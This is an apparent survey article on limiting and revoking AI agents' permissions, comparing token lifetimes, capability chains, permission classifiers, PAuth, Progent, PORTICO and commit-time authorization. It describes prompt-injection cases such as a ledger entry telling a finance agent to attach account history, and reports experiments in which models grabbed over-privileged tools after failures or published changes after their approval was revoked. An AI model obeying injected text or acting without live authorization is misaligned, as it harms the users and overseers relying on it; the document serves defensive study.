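| What the token allows | Recommended lifetime | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Reading internal data | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Low-risk writing | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| High-risk writing | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Running programs or deleting | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

Changing a supplier's bank details is surely a high-risk write, so the 15-minute token for task 3108 already has the maximum lifetime. Services may also accept a token for up to five minutes after it expires, to allow for differences between clocks. The extra time hardly matters for a 90-day token, but it could double the life of a five-minute one.

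The draft gives services 60 seconds to start enforcing a revocation. If monitoring software detected a theft immediately, the thief could use a 15-minute token for an average of 58 seconds instead of 7.5 minutes. Fast revocation is therefore useful even with short-lived tokens, but only if software detects the theft, since few people would react in time.

When an agent passes on access, the draft requires the authorization server to reduce it in at least one way, but a shorter lifetime is enough, so a sub-agent could get every permission the main agent has. The draft's main example gives an agent an hour's permission to create articles, which is twice the maximum in the draft's own guidelines for low-risk writing.

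The check on purpose is harder to fix. Each token states what its task is for, and services must reject requests that clearly don't fit. But a service can judge this only if the description is fairly specific, and for privacy Cruz recommends broad categories such as "research", which could cover almost any request to read data. Services will probably limit access mainly through the permitted actions and resources, with the purpose as a label for later investigation.

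The draft has no official standing. Cruz last revised it in February 2026, and it expired in August. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), a draft published at the end of August, addresses similar problems using existing OAuth features and no new token fields. It also includes rules for replacing refresh tokens safely, so an agent that follows it may keep access long after one access token expires.

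### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, describes a design from Cloudflare, a company that sells network and security services. Someone first writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system works out the most that the agent may do:

ceiling = template ∩ user's permissions ∩ agent service's permissions

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must be in all three sets. The owner of a resource can impose further limits. The agent then gets a credential that expires by the time the task ends, and the host program keeps the matching private key away from the model.

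The ceiling cannot rise during the task. The host program can renew a credential that is about to expire, but each renewal is limited to the original ceiling and cannot extend the task's maximum lifetime. A step-up request cannot exceed the ceiling either, so an agent that needs more access has to start a new task.

The model also protects the part of a request that DPoP doesn't. The host program fixes the complete request, including the recipient and any other details that affect its scope, before the system checks it, and must then send exactly that request. For task 3108, the check could cover the account number as well as the database's address.

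Silverlock's main example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night. It has at most ten minutes to fetch the report, read the ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post a summary to the finance team. One ledger entry contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.

A ten-minute token alone would not stop this attack, because opening support cases is a legitimate part of the task. The system stops it by removing the agent's access to the processor and its support desk as soon as the confidential report arrives, before the model sees any of it. When the agent then tries to open the case, the host program refuses. Even a token limited to one task can grant too much access during that task, and revoking some permissions partway through may matter as much as revoking them all on time.

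Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through a destination the company has approved. The model also relies on each task having one clear source of authority. If an agent works for a whole team and only some members are allowed to see revenue figures, it may reveal those figures in a reply to someone who isn't. Silverlock doubts that anyone can fully solve this problem yet.

### Chained capability tokens

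Subramanian and Sengupta's September 2026 proposal is for agents that deal with many independent companies. In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. Atlas gives a flight agent a token to reserve seats for up to $1,500 and gives other agents tokens for hotels and restaurants. Each token refers to the one above it, so an airline can trace the chain back to the user and check that no agent passed on more authority than it had.

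At first, the agents can only hold reservations. After the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes the holding tokens and issues booking tokens with exact amounts. The user can cancel everything by revoking Atlas's token, if the airlines and hotels check the chain.

Narrowing each token doesn't by itself protect the total budget. If Atlas gave four agents $1,500 each, every token would be within the $5,000 limit, but together the agents could spend $6,000. The airline would have no reason to object, because it sees only its own chain. Atlas, or another program with access to all the tokens, has to track the total.

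The main alternative to such tokens is an access control list, in which each resource has a list of the people and programs that may use it. Subramanian and Sengupta compare the two using a table with resources as rows and agents as columns, where a list is one row and an agent's tokens are one column. They argue that tokens work better when agents come and go quickly and pass tasks to one another. If airlines and hotels used lists, each would have to add an entry for every new agent and delete it after the trip. With tokens, Atlas can give access to an agent the airline has never heard of, and the airline only has to check the chain.

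Lists have two advantages for dealing with old access. An administrator can see everyone who can use a resource by reading one list, and can revoke a program's access by deleting one line. Tokens are scattered among the agents that have them, so the proposal needs extra mechanisms to revoke them. The case for tokens is strong when a holiday involves a dozen companies, but weaker for the finance agent, whose employer controls both the agent and the supplier database. The employer could add an entry to the database's list at 9 a.m. and delete it when the task is finished.

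### A precedent at GitHub

GitHub already gives each workflow job its own token, which expires when the job ends. According to GitHub's documentation, the token also has a maximum lifetime, which on GitHub's own machines is six hours, the same as the job's time limit. Its permissions cover only the repository that contains the workflow.

The token can end with the job because GitHub runs the job and detects when it finishes. An AI agent's task often has no clear end. The finance agent may report that it has changed the bank details, and the manager may reply that the address needs changing too. GitHub's approach therefore works best for agents that do a defined job and stop, such as one that reviews a single code change.

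GitHub customers who use their own machines can run a job for up to five days, but GitHub can refresh the job's token for only 24 hours. For longer jobs, it tells them to use a personal access token or another form of login. The longest jobs may therefore use the kind of credential that short-lived tokens were supposed to replace.

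## How can a system tell which permissions a task needs?

The token for task 3108 could be narrow because the company's task system had already recorded the supplier and the operation. Most requests to an agent are less specific. A manager might type "sort out the new bank details for supplier 417". Before the authorization server can issue a token, the system has to work out that this request requires reading one email and editing one record.

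A system may grant a permission the task doesn't need (over-granting), which the agent may then use if it follows an injected instruction. It may also withhold one the task does need (under-granting), so that the task fails or a person has to step in. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading language models made both mistakes. It also cites an Anthropic classifier, built to reduce permission prompts, that missed 17% of 52 overeager actions.

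Researchers have tried predicting the permissions from the task description, deriving exact checks from the description's wording, and penalizing the agent for using privilege so that it plans to use less.

### Predicting permissions from the description

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested permission prediction on an invented company with six departments. A language model wrote 600 tasks for the company's staff and labelled each task with the permissions it needs from a set of 15. An independent expert check of the labels found almost perfect agreement.

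The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The department's role must include it, a classifier must give it a high enough probability based on the task description, and no rule may prohibit combining it with another permission. The required probability is 0.8 for the most dangerous group of permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the safest. The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks in about 14 minutes and tested it on the other 100.

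To compare the checks, Noyan gave each permission a risk weight. Four permissions count 3, eight count 2 and three count 1, which makes 31 in total. The score is

exposure removed = weight of the permissions withheld ÷ 31

| Checks in use | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
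| Role limits, classifier and prohibition rules | 84.4% | 23% |

The score counts every permission withheld, including those the task needed. Suppose a task needs only read access to the database, which has weight 3. A perfect system would withhold everything else and score 28/31, or 90%. A system that withheld that permission too would score 100%, but the task would fail. Role limits add 0.2 points to the classifier's score, all from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

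Noyan's averages also show roughly how much exposure a classifier could remove without withholding permissions that tasks need. With the classifier alone, the agent kept permissions weighing 4.89 per task, of which 0.53 was unnecessary, so the tasks needed at least 4.36. The 21% of tasks that lost a needed permission lost a weight of at least 1 each, which adds at least 0.21 to the average. A classifier that made no mistakes would therefore have removed at most 85.3% of the exposure, and a system could exceed that only by withholding needed permissions. The wrongly withheld permissions inflate the 84.4% only slightly (by about one or two points, if each affected task lost a single permission), but a system can score close to the maximum and still fail a fifth of its tasks.

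The 84.4% reduction is measured against an agent that has all 15 permissions, which few companies would allow. Compared with an agent already limited to a department's role, the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure. The roles were also very broad, with one for each department, and the engineering role had a weight of 26 out of 31. Narrower roles would reduce exposure by more than the 27.9% measured here, but the gap between role limits and task limits is still large.

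### The classifier's mistakes

Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. The share of tasks that lost a needed permission had to be below 10%, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions. At the recommended setting, precision was 0.915, but 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed. At that rate, an agent that does 40 tasks a day would fail or ask for help about eight times.

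Noyan also gave the job to Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, with six worked examples in its instructions. The table compares the two at a slightly looser setting.

| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that lost a needed permission | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks that got an unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Average risk weight of unneeded permissions | 0.63 | 1.12 |
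| Precision | 0.897 | 0.842 |

Haiku breaks fewer tasks but leaves more permissions for an attacker to use. Its loosest setting cut under-granting to 10%, but precision fell to 0.697. With only 100 test tasks, the true value behind the 11% could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%, so Haiku might meet the limit on lost permissions, though it would still fail on precision. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from October 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

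Noyan thinks a better model might not fix the over-granting, because some of the permissions are too coarse. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted over-granting, and it covers both harmless and highly sensitive records. Splitting it in two would let the classifier grant access to the harmless records alone. Another simple improvement was to use a fixed list, instead of the classifier, to decide when a task may send email outside the company. In a trial calculation, this cut the share of tasks denied a permission they needed from 21% to 18%. The remaining under-granting is harder to fix because it is spread over 12 permissions.

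None of the three prohibition rules ever fired on the trained classifier's output. One of them, which applies everywhere except the data department, stops an agent that can read the database from also sending web requests, because with both permissions it could copy records to an outside address. Noyan then removed the classifier to test whether the rules would help if an attacker got past it. In three departments they cut the role's risk weight by 11.5% to 13.6%, and in the other three they changed nothing. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data.

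Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions in a forbidden pair. Each lost one permission because its department's role happened to include the other. Noyan argues that the rules should apply while the agent works, blocking the second permission only after the agent has used the first. This approach sounds right but is untested.

### PAuth: turning a request into checks

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only establish that a task needs permission to send money. The amount and the recipient would still be up to the agent. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, designed PAuth to control those details as well. In their example, a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account. The process goes as follows:

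1. The user signs the request, so the agent can't alter it, and the agent's software sends it to both banks with a description of the available tools.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model has no access to outside data, so instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it.
3. Ordinary software at Chase picks out the parts of the program that determine the payment and discards the rest. The result, which the designers call a slice, says that Chase should expect a payment to the Citi account, equal to the Citi balance divided by four, if that balance is over $1,000.
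4. The software turns the slice into rules that it can check quickly. No language model takes part from here on.
5. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which also records the query that produced the number.
6. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is over 1,000, divides by four, and compares the result and the recipient with the agent's request.

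If a prompt injection makes the agent ask for $301 or name a different recipient, the request doesn't match and Chase asks the user about that specific payment. Unlike Rich Authorization Requests, PAuth can handle an amount that nobody knows until Citi replies.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping, most of them from AgentDojo. They also wrote 634 bad calls, which changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth let all 100 tasks finish without asking the user anything and stopped all 634 bad calls. In one shopping task, the bank would release a payment only if the item cost less than $80, the agent had added it to the basket, and the amount matched the basket's total.

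The researchers had edited some of those 100 tasks. With the original wording, only 71 finished without a question to the user. One of the others asked the agent to "check and update my rent payment", and the researchers added that the new rent was 1,200. Another asked it to add a colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels, and they named the channels. So the perfect score applies to requests that leave nothing to interpretation. "Stopped" means that the service asks the user, who could still say yes.

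More seriously, the rules can't cover a value that a language model has to extract from a document. PAuth represents such a value with a placeholder that matches nothing, so the service always asks for approval. If the finance manager writes "pay this week's invoices", the amounts are inside the invoices, and every payment will probably need approval. The agent can avoid this by reading the documents first and rewriting the request with the amounts filled in and highlighted, but then the manager has to check the new text before signing it.

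PAuth also requires each service to run a language model, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in the tests. Each service sees the user's whole request, and Chase also learns the Citi balance. A company could put a trusted intermediary in front of services that don't support PAuth, but security would then depend on the intermediary, which would hold the OAuth tokens.

### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

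PAuth works best when the request contains the whole plan. Often it doesn't, and the agent finds out what it has to do along the way. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use the example of a user who tells an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. (Progent, like PAuth, stopped nearly all the attacks through old approvals in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.)

At the start, a language model reads the request and writes a policy, which is a list of allowed tools with conditions on how the agent may use them. Here the policy allows only a search for that email. Ordinary software checks every call against the policy and blocks anything it doesn't list. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack, so the language model proposes a policy that also allows reading messages and posting. Software compares the two policies mathematically:

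- If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, it takes effect at once.
- If it allows any call that the old one didn't, somebody has to approve it.

Reading messages and posting to Slack therefore need approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the policy is narrowed to allow posting only to alice, which doesn't need approval. One of the messages the agent reads contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow sending email, and adding that permission would need approval even if the injection fools the model that writes the policies.

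On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The first policy, without updates, reduced it to 2.5%. On the ASB benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion. When a careful person reviewed the policies for AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

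Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would rarely have to decide anything. But Shi and colleagues had allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task in advance. This probably kept expansions down, and it let the agent read things its task didn't require. The 1.0% is a good result against attacks, but unlike Noyan's figures, it doesn't measure over-granting.

### Charging the agent for privilege

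Elastic least privilege, the October 2026 proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, doesn't try to predict what a task needs. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to an outer limit set by its owner. Borrowing costs points from a budget that refills slowly, and the agent can see the price of each option before it chooses. A separate program issues the permissions and keeps the accounts, so the model can't overspend. The cost per minute is

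cost = s × (the sum of h × w, over every borrowed permission)

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking. The factor s rises as the session gets closer to combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send them outside. It is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The system never allows all three.

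In the worked example, a coding assistant has to repair a failing build in a public project. Read access uses 1.5 points a minute, and read and write access together use 12. If the assistant borrows both for 20 minutes, it uses 240 points. If it reads for six minutes, borrows write access for another six and then gives everything back, it uses 93. If a prompt injection hijacks the assistant and makes it try to read one private project after another, it runs out of its 600 points after eight projects. These figures come from a short simulation whose settings the researchers chose to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that it works.

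The proposal depends on whether models take prices into account. Some of the same researchers tested part of this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026). They reused the 544 scenarios from the earlier test of 11 agents, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), which found that agents overreach more often after another tool fails. In one scenario, an agent has to record an employee's new manager. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, and three bypass it, for instance by writing directly to the database. Any of the six would work, but each ordinary tool fails the first time the agent tries it.

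The researchers ran eight models with and without a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10", and with and without an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most.

| What the model was given | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
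| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% |

On their own, privilege labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The model tried all three ordinary tools and, when each failed, used a powerful one, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The instruction to retry helped more. Labels giving each tool's response time didn't reduce the use of powerful tools in any of the eight models, so the privilege information itself does have some effect.

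Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never turned to a powerful tool too early (1.5% of scenarios), but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually reported the three errors and stopped. For five of the eight models, even with the best combination, the agent finished fewer than a third of the tasks without a powerful tool. The experiment didn't limit what the models could spend, so the budget, the part of the proposal that doesn't rely on the model's cooperation, remains untested.

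### When the description is vague, wrong or hostile

Noyan's classifier, PAuth and Progent all start from a description of the task, so their results can be no better than that description. Suppose a thief posing as supplier 417 emails the finance manager a new account number, and the manager forwards the email to the agent with the words "please deal with this".

Noyan's classifier has no way to get clarification of what "this" means. It can only give a low probability, which leaves the agent with too little access, or rely on the email's text, which lets the thief help write the task description. Noyan accepts that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description" and relies on the role limits and prohibition rules to contain the damage. The role limits wouldn't help here, since a finance role that covers this work has to include editing bank details. All 600 tasks were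 legitimate, so it is unknown how often an attacker could fool the classifier.

PAuth would handle the vague request better. Because the account number is in a document, the supplier database would display the exact number and request the manager's approval for the change. But the manager would compare it with the number in the thief's email, and the two would match. Sharma and colleagues assume an unambiguous request and a user who reviews it carefully. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which the agent can reduce by reading its interpretation back to the user.

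The PAuth paper also argues that translation mistakes are fairly safe, because a wrong rule will almost always block a legitimate call and is very unlikely to match a harmful one by chance. This is convincing for random mistakes, but less so if the service's model and the agent's model misread the request in the same way. If both take "the rent" to mean the office rent when the manager meant the warehouse rent, the agent's payment will match the rule and nobody will be asked to confirm it. PAuth will also enforce a wrong account number if the manager types one.

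Progent treats the user's request as trustworthy and everything the agent reads later as suspect. Its first policy would probably let the agent read the email but require approval to edit bank details. Shi and colleagues tested attacks that told the policy-writing model to allow the attacker's tools, with a user who approved everything, and found that the success rate rose only slightly. They admit that a vague request or a mistaken approval can still produce a policy that is too broad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly argues that hostile text in a tool's results may lead the update step to relax the policy. The approval rule prevents this from happening without the user's knowledge, but Alice's list of jobs and the thief's email would both lead to a request for more access, and the user would have to tell them apart.

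Elastic least privilege is the least exposed to a bad description because its limits don't depend on the description. The email is untrusted input, the supplier's records are sensitive, and editing them changes something outside the session, so the system would refuse the edit whatever the manager or the thief had written. It would also refuse a genuine change of bank unless the owner approved an exception. The limits do depend on correct labels. Parkinson and colleagues warn that if someone wrongly labels a tool as unable to send data outside, the agent can put together the forbidden combination without being refused.

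In each of these designs, the manager may approve the thief's account number. In task 3108, the manager phoned the supplier first, and that call is still the only step that would expose the fraud.

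## When should a permission end?

The token for task 3108 expires at 9.15 because somebody guessed that the job would take less than 15 minutes. The company could instead end the permission as soon as the agent has changed the bank details. It could have the supplier database check, at the moment of the edit, that the approval still holds. Or it could suspend the permission whenever the agent changes, for example when the company switches it to a new model.

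Researchers have worked much more on granting permissions than on ending them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found that only 72 of the 435 works it covered dealt with an agent's authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them while the agent is working or to make them expire. Most designs that do this date from June 2026 or later.

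### A clock time

Expiry is the easiest rule to apply because a service only has to check the time. But the end of a task depends on more than elapsed time, so a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. Shortening the token's lifetime reduces the first problem but makes the second worse.

Suppose the finance agent's tasks take five minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are much longer. If m is the average length and L is the token's lifetime, then

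share of tasks that outlast the token = e^(−L/m)

average time left on the token after the task = L − m(1 − e^(−L/m))

For an agent that does 40 tasks a day, this gives:

| Token lifetime | Tasks interrupted per day | Average time left after the task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14.7 | 1.8 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 2.0 | 10.2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0.1 | 25 minutes |
| 1 hour | Almost none | 55 minutes |

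With a 30-minute token, the agent is interrupted only about once in ten days, but after each task ends, its permissions last on average five times as long as the task took. Renewing the token would prevent interruptions, but the system would then have to check whether the task was still running, which it can't tell from elapsed time.

A clock also suits fast programs badly. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent that makes 100 calls per time step with a token that lasts 60 steps. If the company revokes the agent's access at the start and the service relies on expiry alone, the agent makes 6,000 unauthorized calls. A person making one request per step would make 60. Parakhin's alternative is a credential that covers a fixed number of calls, after which the agent has to ask for a new one. The two limits are

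calls after revocation ≤ speed × token lifetime

calls after revocation ≤ n, the number of calls the credential covers

With a limit of n = 50 calls, the simulated agent made 50 calls. Sending out the revocation immediately allowed 500, because the message took five steps to arrive. These numbers follow directly from the settings, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't test a real system. A call limit without an expiry time also leaves unused access in place. An agent that finishes its task after three calls can still make the other 47 next month.

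### The end of a subtask

PORTICO, the system that Santos-Grueiro built to deal with lingering authority, ends a permission when the work that justified it ends. It stands between a coding agent's language model and its tools, and checks every call. Before the agent starts, somebody writes a task contract. In the timeout example, the setting goes from an API file into a serialization file, which converts data for storage or sending. The main terms of the contract are:

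| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permissions at the start | Read and edit the API file and its tests |
| Permissions on request | Read and edit the serialization file, and read its tests |
| What ends the extra permissions | The tests pass, the subtask is complete, or the phase of work ends |
| Always forbidden | Reading the packaging notes, editing the list of required packages, contacting outside computers |

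The run then goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with the API file, its tests and the command that runs them.
2. It tries to read the packaging notes. PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests access to the serialization file. PORTICO finds a matching rule and issues two handles, one for reading and one for writing. Each handle is a reference that works for one file and one kind of operation until the grant closes.
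4. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes both handles from the list of tools that the model sees.
6. The agent tries an old handle again. PORTICO refuses because the grant has closed.

Only the result of a test that PORTICO launched itself, a signal from the software that runs the workflow, or an instruction from an authenticated person can trigger step 5. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO logs the statement but takes no other action. This prevents a prompt injection from keeping a grant open or reopening one that has closed.

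Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that started with the same permissions and made the same grants at the same steps, but never withdrew a grant. Both systems completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused every time and the other system allowed it every time. In a second test, scripts tried to make six forbidden writes with old handles. PORTICO allowed none and the other system allowed all six. The results were the same in six further cases with a live model, which covered file edits, changes to a project's version history, and network requests.

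The split is unsurprising, since a system that never withdraws permissions will accept old ones. Santos-Grueiro describes the write test as a check that the protocol works, and doesn't use the live cases to estimate how often attacks would succeed. I find it more informative that withdrawing permissions didn't reduce task completion in those ten runs. But in a wider set of 42 cases on real Python projects, PORTICO completed only 31, while the system that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or gave the agent no way to reopen it, and sometimes the model didn't request the permission again. A subtask rule can therefore also end a permission in the middle of the work if somebody has misjudged where the subtask ends.

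On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, a version of PORTICO with only the starting permissions succeeded in 21% of runs. The full version, which lets the agent request more permissions, succeeded in 87% and never went outside the contract. With a fixed list of allowed tools, the agent succeeded in 97% of runs but went out of scope in 8%.

These results depend on the contracts, which PORTICO enforces whether they are right or wrong. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added a rule that granted the wrong file, the agent got access to that file. The study also scored the runs against these contracts, so "out of scope" means outside what somebody had written in a contract. Eight templates covered 70 tasks, which suggests that a company wouldn't have to write each contract from scratch, but the study didn't measure how long contracts take to write.

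Every tool call also has to pass through PORTICO. If the agent can reach a file through a command or network connection that PORTICO doesn't control, closing the grant doesn't block that route. A call that passed the check before the tests finished can still take effect afterwards, unless the system checks the handle again just before the change.

For task 3108, a contract could end the permission when the supplier database confirms one successful edit. If that happened at 9.04, the agent would have no permission left by the time of an injection at 9.10.

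### Validity at the moment of action

Suppose the agent reads the manager's approval at 9.01. At 9.02, the supplier phones to say that the new account isn't open yet, and the manager withdraws the approval. At 9.04, the agent sends the change to the database. The token hasn't expired and the subtask is unfinished. If the database checks only the token and whether anyone has altered the supplier's record, it will still make the change.

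Surapani and colleagues would check authorization each time an agent calls a tool. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, moves the check later still, to the moment when the service makes a change permanent, which programmers call the commit. The service checks the authority and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nobody can withdraw the approval between the two. This is commit-time authorization, and it has five conditions. For task 3108 they might be:

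| Condition | What has to be true at the moment of the edit |
|---|---|
| Live grant | The manager's approval still stands |
| Current premises | The supplier's record is the same version that the manager approved changing |
| Completed dependencies | The record of the phone call to the supplier is complete |
| Exact match | The request changes supplier 417 to the approved account number |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled task 3108 or replaced it with another task |

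A policy can leave out the premises, dependencies or path if they don't matter for a particular kind of change, but it must always require a live grant and an exact match.

One approval has to meet all the conditions by itself. In the paper's example, somebody gives approval 3 when a support ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it.

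| | Still in force? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A careless service might ask whether there is an approval in force, and find approval 3. It might then ask whether there is an approval for version 8, and find approval 4. Both answers are true, but nobody currently approves a change to version 8. In logical notation, the correct and faulty checks differ only in their order:

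correct: ∃ approval J such that, ∀ condition c, J meets c

faulty: ∀ condition c, ∃ approval J such that J meets c

CommitGate, the program that runs the checks, prevents this by requiring every piece of evidence to carry the identifier of its approval. Santos-Grueiro found the faulty combination only in constructed cases, so it may be rare in practice.

When a permission should end can depend on facts outside the approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share permission to buy one item. If the first agent has already reserved it, the second still has a valid credential but nothing left to buy.

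The indivisible check is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the records. The approval service can then issue a reservation, a single-use permission that covers only the exact change and expires within seconds. If the manager withdraws the approval during those seconds, the change can still go through. This design relies on an expiry time again, though a much shorter one than most tokens have.

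### Approvals in real products

To find out whether such failures occur in practice, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, the notices that developers publish about flaws in their software. The flaws, since fixed, were in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code.

In 12 of the 17, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor, for instance, showed users a command without some of its arguments, then ran the full command. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. If an OpenClaw user approved a script and somebody then rewrote it, the product would still run it.

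In 12 of the 17 advisories, the products went beyond what the approvals covered while those approvals were still in force, so ending them sooner would not have fixed the problem. In the other five, a shorter lifetime would have left less time for something to change, but only a check on the relevant fact would have detected the change. The advisories don't show how common these failures are. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw, and the classification is Santos-Grueiro's own.

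### What agents do after losing approval

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that an approval has ended. In one experiment, agents fixed old bugs in a Python library and published the result to a production system. After the agent had read the production approval, the release service revoked it without telling the agent. When the service checked only that the target hadn't changed, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published in all 12 of their runs. The code passed its tests each time, so a score based on the code alone would have counted all 12 runs as successes.

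When the service checked the approval as well, it refused every production write whose approval had been revoked. In 11 of 12 runs, the agents then published to a separately approved staging system, as instructed, and in the other run the agent stopped. None had asked about the approval's status before first trying to publish. Two smaller models rarely got far enough to publish anything, so we can learn little about revocation from their runs.

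A larger experiment tested whether notifying the agent helps. Each model did 18 tasks, and in each one somebody withdrew an approval or altered a fact the approval depended on. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. The agent got either no signal, a notice of what had happened, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task by making an unauthorized change when the service didn't stop it.

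| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs. With no signal, the agents couldn't have discovered the change in 22 of the 36 cases. In the other 14, rereading the data would have revealed it, but GPT still made 8 unauthorized changes and Gemma made 13.

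The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change along with its preparations, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped mainly when the model used it, which GPT did after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in only 12. A company should therefore notify its agents when an approval ends, but it can't rely on notices alone, because the approval may end after the agent last reads anything.

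### The cost of the final check

CommitGate's approval check took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that checked the same evidence under the same rules. That difference is the time added by using a general-purpose checker. The time needed to check authority at all is some part of the 47 to 57 milliseconds that the complete process took.

Lost work may matter more than the delay. If 16 workers get approval to change the same version of a record, the first change creates a new version and makes the other 15 approvals out of date. In the tests, exactly one request in 16 succeeded when all of them had the same target and enough time. Even a harmless edit can invalidate an approval. If a colleague corrected supplier 417's phone number at 9.02, the approval to change its bank details would fail unless the policy ignored changes to the phone number. Somebody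 has to specify each narrower condition of this kind correctly.

### A change in the agent

The manager who approved task 3108 had a particular agent in mind. If the company switches that agent to a new model at 9.02, the approval is unchanged but a different program is using it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when a permission should survive such a change. They describe six kinds:

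| Kind of change | How it might affect the finance agent |
|---|---|
| Control | The company replaces its model or instructions |
| Tools | The agent gets a new payment tool |
| Delegation | It starts a sub-agent |
| Phase of the task | It moves from drafting a payment to sending one |
| Source of instructions | It saves text from an invoice in its memory as a rule |
| Safeguards | The company turns off logging or an approval step |

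The change of phase is easy to miss, because the agent and its tools stay exactly the same while the possible harm grows.

Zhang and Zhang's proposal has two separate limits. When the user grants a permission, a list records the kinds of change that it may survive. If any other change occurs, a monitor outside the agent suspends the permission before the next protected action, however minor that action is. The user also sets a ceiling, B, which is the most the agent may ever do under the grant. The permissions active at time t are

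P(t) = proposed permissions ∩ B

The active permissions can shrink freely, but they can grow only if evidence, such as a record of successful work, justifies it, and never beyond B. Only a new grant from the user can raise B.

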